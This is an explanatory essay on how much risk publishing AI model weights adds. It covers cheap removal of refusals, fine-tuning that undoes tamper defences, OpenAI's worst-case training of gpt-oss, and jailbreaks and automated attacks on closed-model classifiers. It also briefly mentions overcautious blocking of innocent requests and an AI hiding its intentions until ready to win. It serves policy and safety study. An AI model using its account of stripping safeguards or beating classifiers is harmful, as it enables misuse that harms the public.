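Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open model in April. When Anthropic announced Mythos that month, he wrote, people spoke of it as a new class of cyber weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had since matched Mythos's ability, and more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert did expect a clear rise in cybersecurity incidents, which would be bad for society, but he thought this would be a faster continuation of existing trends, not a sudden jump. He treated the warnings about open models as a testable prediction and thought it was about to be proved wrong.

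According to *GLM-5.3*, Blanco's (2026) Spanish-language summary of the post, Lambert also argued that public information links most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models. He admitted that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years to emerge. Blanco adds that a serious attack may go untraced to any particular model, especially when no provider has a log.

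The bigger problem with the comparison to April is that defenders had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had it immediately, before anyone had repaired the flaws it could find. So a quiet September is partly evidence that keeping Mythos closed worked. Even if Lambert was right, the added risk would be well above zero, because he expected more incidents.

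When Lambert revisited the post on 30 October, after the wave of critical vulnerabilities, he stood by most of it. He still thought that some warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals, and that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page. Lambert took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, and he expected people to get by.

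He mainly took back the word "fine". He was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and wrote that he should have defined it more carefully. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He wrote that his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance, so his case again depends on how quickly defenders use them.

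## The case that the added risk depends on the model and the user

Some people argue that no single figure describes the added risk of publishing a model's weights, because the risk depends on what the model can do, who wants to misuse it, and what those people could use instead. Publishing the weights of a model that can only write clumsy marketing copy adds almost no risk because criminals have little use for it, while publishing those of a model that can break into a bank's network may add a great deal.

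Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines these conditions in one formula. Let q be how much a model would help a certain group of people. While the weights stay private, the group looks for an equivalent, such as a rival model, a stolen copy or access through a middleman. If the group finds one at random, at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives the group the model at once, so at that date it has added

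added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year. At that rate, publication adds 39% of the help the model can give them after one year, and only 15% after two. Opportunists with no skills or contacts have a rate near zero, so publication adds nearly all of the help they can get from the model. A state that already has an equivalent model gains nothing from publication.

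If having the model raises anyone's chance of a successful attack by 40 percentage points, after a year, publication has added about 40 points for the opportunist, 15 for the sophisticated attacker and none for the state. If the model raises the chance by only one point, publication cannot add more than one point for any of them.

Nobody has measured these rates. The formula also mixes two effects, because Commey counts other companies' open models as substitutes. And it measures capability rather than harm. A ransomware gang may do far more damage with 15 extra points than a teenager with 40.

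### What the model can do

Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He welcomed industry proposals to require safety tests only for the most capable models, which would exempt weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

This support may soon apply to few of the best open models. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 by the end of that month. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and points out that the company has never released an open model. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check where it would draw the line, but it doesn't make the condition wrong.

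Developers have to check the condition separately for each kind of harm, because an image model that is useless to a hacker can still make sexual pictures of real people.

Tse and colleagues turned the capability condition into a release procedure in November 2026. A model is in the green zone if its risk would stay broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards or trained it for malicious purposes, and its developer can then publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates whether to publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

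A model's zone depends on where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the damage. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once suppliers screen DNA orders more carefully. Tse and colleagues leave developers to weigh these factors by "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

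Özcan and colleagues earlier proposed letting only verified researchers download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. They compare this with UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data. But a single leak turns a restricted download into an open release, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting researchers work with a model without giving them the weights, which avoids such leaks but rules out some of the research that people want open models for.

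In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes adding a financial incentive. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would give developers a reason to make their models safe enough to publish.

Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may call for different decisions if attackers can already get an equivalent of one but not of the other.

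### Who wants to misuse it

Developers are often vague about whom they are trying to stop. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve leading developers and found that some used labels such as "low-skilled actor" without defining them, and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on this, although they have the least control over their models after release.

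Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The levels of AI skill rise from typing requests into an existing app to running a model oneself, building software around it, changing its weights, and inventing new methods. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang does not rank attackers by how much they gain from published weights, but the attributes help readers work this out.

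A novice gains little from downloading the original model. If the closed model refuses to help him, the downloaded one may refuse too, and he doesn't know how to change it. He may also lack the hardware to run it. He gains more once someone else removes the refusals and offers the modified model through a simple website. Of the abilities that published weights provide, removing refusals therefore matters most to a novice, even though he never does it himself.

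Commey's opportunists gain nearly the full benefit of a release because the formula assumes they can use the model. Elsewhere, Commey assumes, also for illustration, that a published model's safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. How much novices gain therefore depends mostly on how easily they can find and run a copy with the safeguards removed.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiologist who acts alone, with a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. He already knows the science, so he would mainly want help with planning. The benefit of published weights for him would probably be privacy, because a closed service would have many chances to notice him over months of suspicious questions. Zhang rates him as able to run his own model, but also says he has little experience beyond consumer apps. If the description is right and the rating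 wrong, he would need someone else to run an open model for him and would lose much of that privacy.

The other example is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million who expect to finish a job within a week. They can build software around a model, so they could run one on rented machines and try many targets without leaving a record at an AI company. Privacy and volume matter most to them. They are one skill level below people who can change a model's weights, so they would probably download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed.

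Skilled criminals like these are usually expected to gain the most from open weights, because they can use a model well but can't build or steal one. That seems right while copies stripped of their safeguards are hard to find or run. Once such copies are easy to use, each novice may gain more than each skilled criminal, although the skilled criminals may still do more of the damage.

The intelligence service of a major power may have its own models, stolen weights or accounts under false names, in which case publication adds little risk. Smaller states have more to gain from publication. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a state may have no leading model of its own, and is unlikely to want an American company to read its weapons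 scientists' questions. With the weights, it could train the model on its own secret data, and nobody could cut off its access.

Tse and colleagues point out that one release of a model's weights reaches every kind of attacker at once. A release can therefore be dangerous because of what it gives criminals, even if it gives major powers nothing.

The number of opportunists, meaning attackers who would act only if a model were easy to get, may matter more than anything else about the attackers. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting benefits as well as harms. Keeping the model under controlled access was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. According to Commey, nobody has measured how many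 opportunists there are.

### Whether small harms will give a warning

Alexander thinks society can wait for evidence of harm before restricting open models. He argues from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and from COVID that people hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly, or overreact, once one begins. He concludes that campaigners should push for early restrictions only when the first small disaster would come too late to act. He thinks an AI takeover is such a case, because a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Restrictions aimed at criminals using open models can wait, he thinks, because he expects weaker attacks to come first. He thinks governments would panic and ban open models after even an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one.

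The strongest counterargument Alexander raises against his own view is that nobody may attempt an attack while AI goes from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. In an invented example, if that change takes one year and attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt during that year is 39%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it doubles their frequency, the chance rises to 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of no warning.

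Even an attempted attack might not serve as a warning. The median attack on the list Alexander used killed nobody, so doubling its death toll would still leave it at zero. Investigators would also have to discover that a model had helped, which is harder without a company's logs of the model's use.

Alexander also replies, more convincingly, that hacking alone will get people's attention. Attacks on computers are common, and the same general-purpose models can help with both hacking and biology, so a ban prompted by hacking would also limit the danger from biology. But the warning has to come while the published models are still fairly weak, because a ban cannot remove them, and governments have to act before someone publishes a much stronger one.

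### Misjudging the threshold

Without a reliable warning, developers have to depend on tests before release, which are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, covers only what the testers think of and have the resources to try.

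Abilities can also jump between versions. According to the German site KIberblick, Z.ai acknowledges in its documentation for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published about two months earlier, scored 29. Z.ai noticed the jump before it published the weights, but a developer that tested only the older version would have missed it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training, its tools or how they release it.

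Developers do not agree on where the threshold is. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. R1 may still have been less dangerous, because general benchmarks are weak evidence of weapons risk, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check.

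Uncertainty about the threshold strengthens the case for setting it lower for open models, because wrongly publishing a model is harder to reverse than wrongly keeping it closed. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it later, although people lose its benefits in the meantime. If it wrongly publishes one, Tse and colleagues would move the model to the red zone, but the developer could no longer suspend its release. Other people would then have to limit the damage, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders.

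## Removing safeguards from downloaded weights and training in harmful skills

A person with a model's weights can make the model more willing to help with harm by removing its refusals, or more able to help by training it in skills it lacked. Removing refusals is cheap, and people share thousands of altered models online. Training a model in dangerous skills is harder. When OpenAI tried this on a copy of its own open model in 2025, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web.

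### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish cut the refusal rate of a Meta model with 70 billion weights to about 1%, for less than $200 and with a single graphics processor. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from a newer Meta model, Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The journalists used public software that someone else had written, so the job probably took little skill.

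The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, found that altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. These tests are better evidence that the models would answer such prompts than that they were dangerous, because a response may be wrong or useless.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a tool for testing how well open models withstand tampering. They tested 21 of the most popular open models and were able to defeat the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Casper and colleagues go further and argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. The two papers share some authors, including Stephen Casper, so they are not fully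 independent.

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. At the end of May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the US public radio station WYSU (2026). These outnumbered the models altered in other ways, so the total was probably between 6,000 and 12,000. The total doesn't show how many are dangerous, because many are probably small or near-copies of one another, and someone who downloads a large one still needs the hardware to run it.

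Models altered to stop refusing requests work as their makers promise. In a pilot test of whether models would help with terrorism, published in July 2026, two altered models that anyone could download complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But the 27 models tested fully refused only 57% of requests overall, so in many cases there was no refusal to remove.

### How much ability is lost

Removing a model's refusals sometimes lowers its scores on ordinary tasks or changes behavior unrelated to refusing, and the result is harder to predict for the largest models. People have still removed refusals from large open models within days of their release. In July 2026, Vadym Hadetskyi, Dario Pasquini and Artem Sorokin reported on experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

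A skilled team can remove a model's refusals while avoiding most of the damage to its capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI brought gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its scores on tests such as hard science questions. OpenAI built the model and knew it better than anyone, so a typical altered copy on Hugging Face has probably lost more capability.

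A moderate loss of ability hardly matters to someone asking single questions. Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful requests while its refusals are intact, and would help with 90% if someone removed them without reducing its ability. If removing them also reduces its ability by a tenth, it helps with 81%, about four times as many as before.

Small drops in reliability matter more on long tasks. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole job 82% of the time. If removing the safeguards damages the model and lowers its success at each step to 97%, it completes the job only 54% of the time. These numbers are invented, but because errors compound over many steps, a clumsy removal would probably hamper an AI agent carrying out an attack by itself much more than a chatbot answering questions.

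### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make a copy of the model as dangerous as possible. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They studied biology and cybersecurity but left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level there.

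The researchers trained the model further with the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests and for doing well at tasks in biology or hacking. The model had access to the web during this training. They then compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it.

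OpenAI's threshold for concern was the level it calls High. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below High, so a result below o3's counted as reassuring.

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself:

| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
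| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

Wallace and colleagues altered a nearly final version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the release version, reports higher scores for o3 on the last three of these tests, including the multiple-choice one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped to run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these four, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

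The cybersecurity training improved the model even less. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated networks for the models to break into. No model, including o3, completed any of these attacks unaided.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to try that many times, since nobody is watching him, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably give him away.

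Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding web access. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model mostly failed at skills any long task requires, such as managing its time and using its tools properly, and its developer had trained it extensively in these before release. Training it further in harmful skills, the expensive part of the attack, therefore added little.

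That may not hold for every model. An attacker's extra training could add more to a model whose developer had trained it less thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only basic tools.

### What the gpt-oss study can and cannot bound

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models without advancing them significantly. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that they believed "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". OpenAI had an interest in reaching this conclusion because it wanted to publish the model, but it let outside experts review the method. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as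 most urgent.

The study gives a rough upper limit on the danger of one release at one time. If OpenAI, with its own training system and a large budget, could not train the model past the High threshold, a criminal gang in 2025 probably couldn't either. That limit could rise as training methods and tools improve.

But Wallace and colleagues compared altered gpt-oss with different models, so the study does not show how much more dangerous gpt-oss is with its weights published than it would be behind closed access. Measuring that would mean giving people gpt-oss through a service with working safeguards, including any restrictions on a fine-tuning service, and comparing what they achieved that way to what they could do with the weights.

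Invented scores show how far apart the two answers could be. Suppose that on a test of dangerous help, altered gpt-oss scores 40, o3 without refusals scores 45, and people using gpt-oss through a well-guarded service score 10. Altered gpt-oss then scores five points below o3, but publishing its weights has added 30 points compared with the guarded service. The comparison with o3 would show that openness adds no risk only if attackers could get past all of o3's safeguards without any effort, as testing a version without refusals assumes.

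One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected came closer to the right question, proposing to measure how well open models could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that this comparison would reveal little because most of its biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions, and its closed models seldom refused them. The objection is fair, but it also means these tests could hardly detect the value of a closed model's refusals.

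The comparison with other open models is biased in a different way, because Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss to be dangerous and left the other models unmodified. They therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities attackers could already download.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can't put external safeguards around published weights, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves. One approach is to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore harmful behaviour. Researchers measure this tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning the model withstands, often counted in steps, each of which processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.

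Developers of such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step usually uses several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look, but anyone able to fine-tune a model can easily run several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

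Some safeguards fail without an attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly made the defence ineffective. A hospital or software company adapting such a model could therefore remove the protection by accident.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

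A developer can also filter dangerous facts out of the training text to keep the model from learning them. Fine-tuning can then remove the model's refusals, but an attacker still has to teach it the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some models learned from all the text, and others from text that had been filtered to remove documents that seemed related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded between 8% and 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did about as well as chance on questions about dangerous biology when they weren't shown a list of possible answers.

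The researchers then tried to train the missing biology knowledge into the filtered models. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, these models still contained less of it than the unfiltered one. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. Casper and colleagues suggest that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training material might be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that a research team spent more than $200,000 on its relatively harmless material and tests, and infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. A state weapons programme could easily afford that and may already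 have the documents, but a lone novice might give up.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding the defence that disrupts a model's processing blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. An attacker can also supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine.

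This weakness matters more if a model can search well for information on a subject it knows little about. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones. If so, filtering would still protect against attackers who rely on the model to plan the search.

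The results from larger models are mixed. Anthropic reported results similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut the amount from several biology-related sources by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had about as much biology knowledge as they would have expected without the cut. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from. Wallace and colleagues also judged the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a different model, so they could have missed a small loss of knowledge.

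Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. Removing text about a whole field of science can leave a model without facts it would need to cause harm, but researchers who filtered out abusive text did not reliably stop models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because abuse requires no precise knowledge. The same presumably applies to fraudulent emails, which require little beyond ordinary writing.

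O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now worries that his own paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In the summer of 2025, he thought supplying a model with dangerous documents was a minor problem, since a person who had the documents could read them without its help. A year later, AI agents were helping him enormously by automating experiments he already knew how to run. He thinks open models will be safe only if attackers can neither teach them dangerous knowledge nor supply it and get them to reason about it. He says researchers do not yet know how to build such a model.

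O'Brien fears that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. A commenter replied that companies that advertise their filtering tend to publish poor models anyway. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to Moonshot, which both sells access to its Kimi models and publishes their weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters story from October, reported that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the planned release of its weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the Reuters story, said that Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

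The filtered model therefore kept about nine-tenths of its score, and it still outperformed the previous Kimi. Both figures describe the model before any fine-tuning, so an attacker who fine-tunes it might recover some of the lost score. Moonshot said it wanted to reduce hacking ability while preserving general programming skill. The two skills overlap so much that stronger filtering would probably make the model worse at the programming its customers pay for.

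## How well the safeguards on closed models hold

Some people argue that publishing weights adds little risk because attackers can jailbreak closed models anyway. Their best evidence comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain, for every system it had tested. The forbidden information its experts got with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would have given them.

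But the effort the experts needed varied widely between models. They got past one leading model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Another leading model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Closed safeguards therefore range from stopping almost nobody to stopping many, but not all, of the people who try to get past them.

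### What a jailbreak achieves

Jailbreaks range from tricks that get one rude reply to methods that get weeks of reliable help with a weapon. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading models, Xander Davies concentrates on reusable methods, because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with the model and a trick that works on one question in a hundred would be little help.

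Jailbreaks also differ in how much they add to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic's draft scale rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to turn into a working attack, or is easier for criminals to find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

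Anthropic benefits from a scale that rates many jailbreaks of its models as minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. In a July post about a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and that at least eight other models, including Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing he could not have gotten by downloading an open model.

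Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. A closed developer can do this for all its users at once, so a jailbreak of a closed model may not work for long, but nobody can do it for downloaded copies. In *Security Stress Test*, the safety non-profit FAR.AI reports that a single fixed piece of text got the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer many different harmful requests. Anyone who has that text and a copy of the model can keep using both, even if DeepSeek fixes the weakness in later versions.

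### From copied prompts to layered classifiers

In 2023, when developers relied mainly on refusal training, users could often get past ChatGPT's refusals with a prompt copied from an internet forum. UK AISI links later progress in safeguards to companies adding more layers, such as better safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks.

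People spent more than 3,700 hours, about two years of full-time work, trying to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and only one attack fully succeeded, according to UK AISI. A newer version works in two stages. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic reported that this version adds about 1% to computing costs and had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any system it had tested. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. The low cost matters because a developer has to screen every request and would be tempted to leave cheaper products unprotected if screening were expensive.

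How long a safeguard withstands human testers is a poor guide to how long it will withstand automated attacks. UK AISI built a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also beat a classifier OpenAI uses to screen requests. AISI believes no automated attack had done either before. Such an attack probably triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so a developer may be able to stop it by looking for accounts with many blocked requests.

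By the summer of 2026, some closed developers' safeguards were much harder to break than others'. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading closed models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, so the cheapest jailbreak presumably cost around $140 or less.

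Keeping a model's weights private allows its developer to build strong safeguards but doesn't ensure that it will. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Google told WIRED that it tests its models extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

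### Trying again after a refusal

A safeguard that stops 95% of attempts sounds strong, but an attacker can keep trying until the developer bans him. Let j be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. On each attempt he may succeed, with chance j, or fail and lose his account, with chance (1 − j)d. Otherwise he fails, keeps his account and tries again. His chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

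j / (j + (1 − j)d)

If j is 0.05 and d is 0.2, this is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. If he can open ten accounts, each with the same chance, he succeeds at least once about 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on things that a simple jailbreak test leaves out:

| Change to the safeguards | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None (ten accounts, j = 0.05, d = 0.2) | 90% |
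| The developer bans him after half of his failures (d = 0.5) | 63% |
| Jailbreaks succeed a tenth as often (j = 0.005) | 22% |
| The developer keeps him to one account | 21% |

In this example, an identity check that limits him to one account protects people about as well as making jailbreaks ten times rarer. If he runs the model on his own machine, nobody can ban him, so d is zero and the formula gives him a 100% chance of eventually succeeding. He would need 20 attempts on average, even if he left the model's refusals in place.

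Many harmful projects need more than one answer. Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that works 90% of the time and a task that needs 20 answers. If a single refusal is enough to stop him, he finishes the task only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If he can retry refused questions, and each refusal carries a 20% risk of a ban, he finishes about 64% of the time on one account. So a jailbreak that nearly always works on one question may still fail on a long project, but only if the developer reacts quickly to failed attempts.

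The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, attackers learn from their failures, which raises j, and developers learn from theirs, which lowers it. Developers may also ban people much less reliably than the formula assumes.

The formula also doesn't account for attackers who give up, who are central to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer pays a team to attack its safeguards as a misuser would, and measures how much effort the team needs. It then uses that measurement in a model to estimate how many people the extra effort would discourage and how much expected harm would remain.

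Suppose 1,000 novices want to misuse a model, and 900 of them would spend an hour getting past its safeguards but only 50 would spend 70 hours. If the developer improves the safeguards so that a jailbreak takes 70 hours instead of one, 850 people give up. All 850 might return if somebody published a working jailbreak, because they would only have to copy it. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps repairing its safeguards and updating its risk estimate while the model is in use.

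FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 for a jailbreak is less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set on their novices' budgets, so some of those novices could afford one if they knew how to spend the money. But the estimate is a minimum for the two best-defended models, and few people with that much money would want to spend it on a jailbreak that the developer might block the next day.

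Calculations about novices are of little use for judging the risk from a state or a well-funded gang, which could easily spend 70 hours trying to get past safeguards. Strong safeguards on a closed model may only delay misuse by such groups, but the delay still gives defenders time to prepare.

### Where closed safeguards are weak

The seven-hour result came from biology, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. UK AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of malicious request, and some models answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

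Misuse in cybersecurity is harder to block because honest users and criminals often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, are meant to block malware, ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, as well as the building of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), though security professionals also build these legitimately. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding the hardest flaws but lets users look for ones that other widely available models can already find, and criminals can do a good deal with the help that is still allowed.

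Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve something like malware, though separate classifiers cover some of the topics they leave out. But a request for a persuasive email to a customer looks much the same whether the sender is honest or not. If the closed model would write most fraudulent emails anyway, publishing its weights can't remove much protection against them.

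A developer can catch more harmful requests if it accepts blocking more harmless ones. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably innocent, far more than with any earlier model. It later adjusted the biology classifiers, which had been sending too many harmless questions to a less capable model. Unnecessary blocks give honest users a reason to switch to an open model, as Hugging Face did when a commercial model hindered its response to a break-in. Commercial pressure may therefore weaken the safeguards on closed models even when stronger ones are technically possible.

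Safeguards on closed models can get worse from one version to the next. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested whether models would comply with requests to persuade people of extreme views. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests, including ones about mass murder and child sexual abuse, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with less than 10%.

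UK AISI also found that more capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks most of these differences come from how much effort a company puts into its defences.
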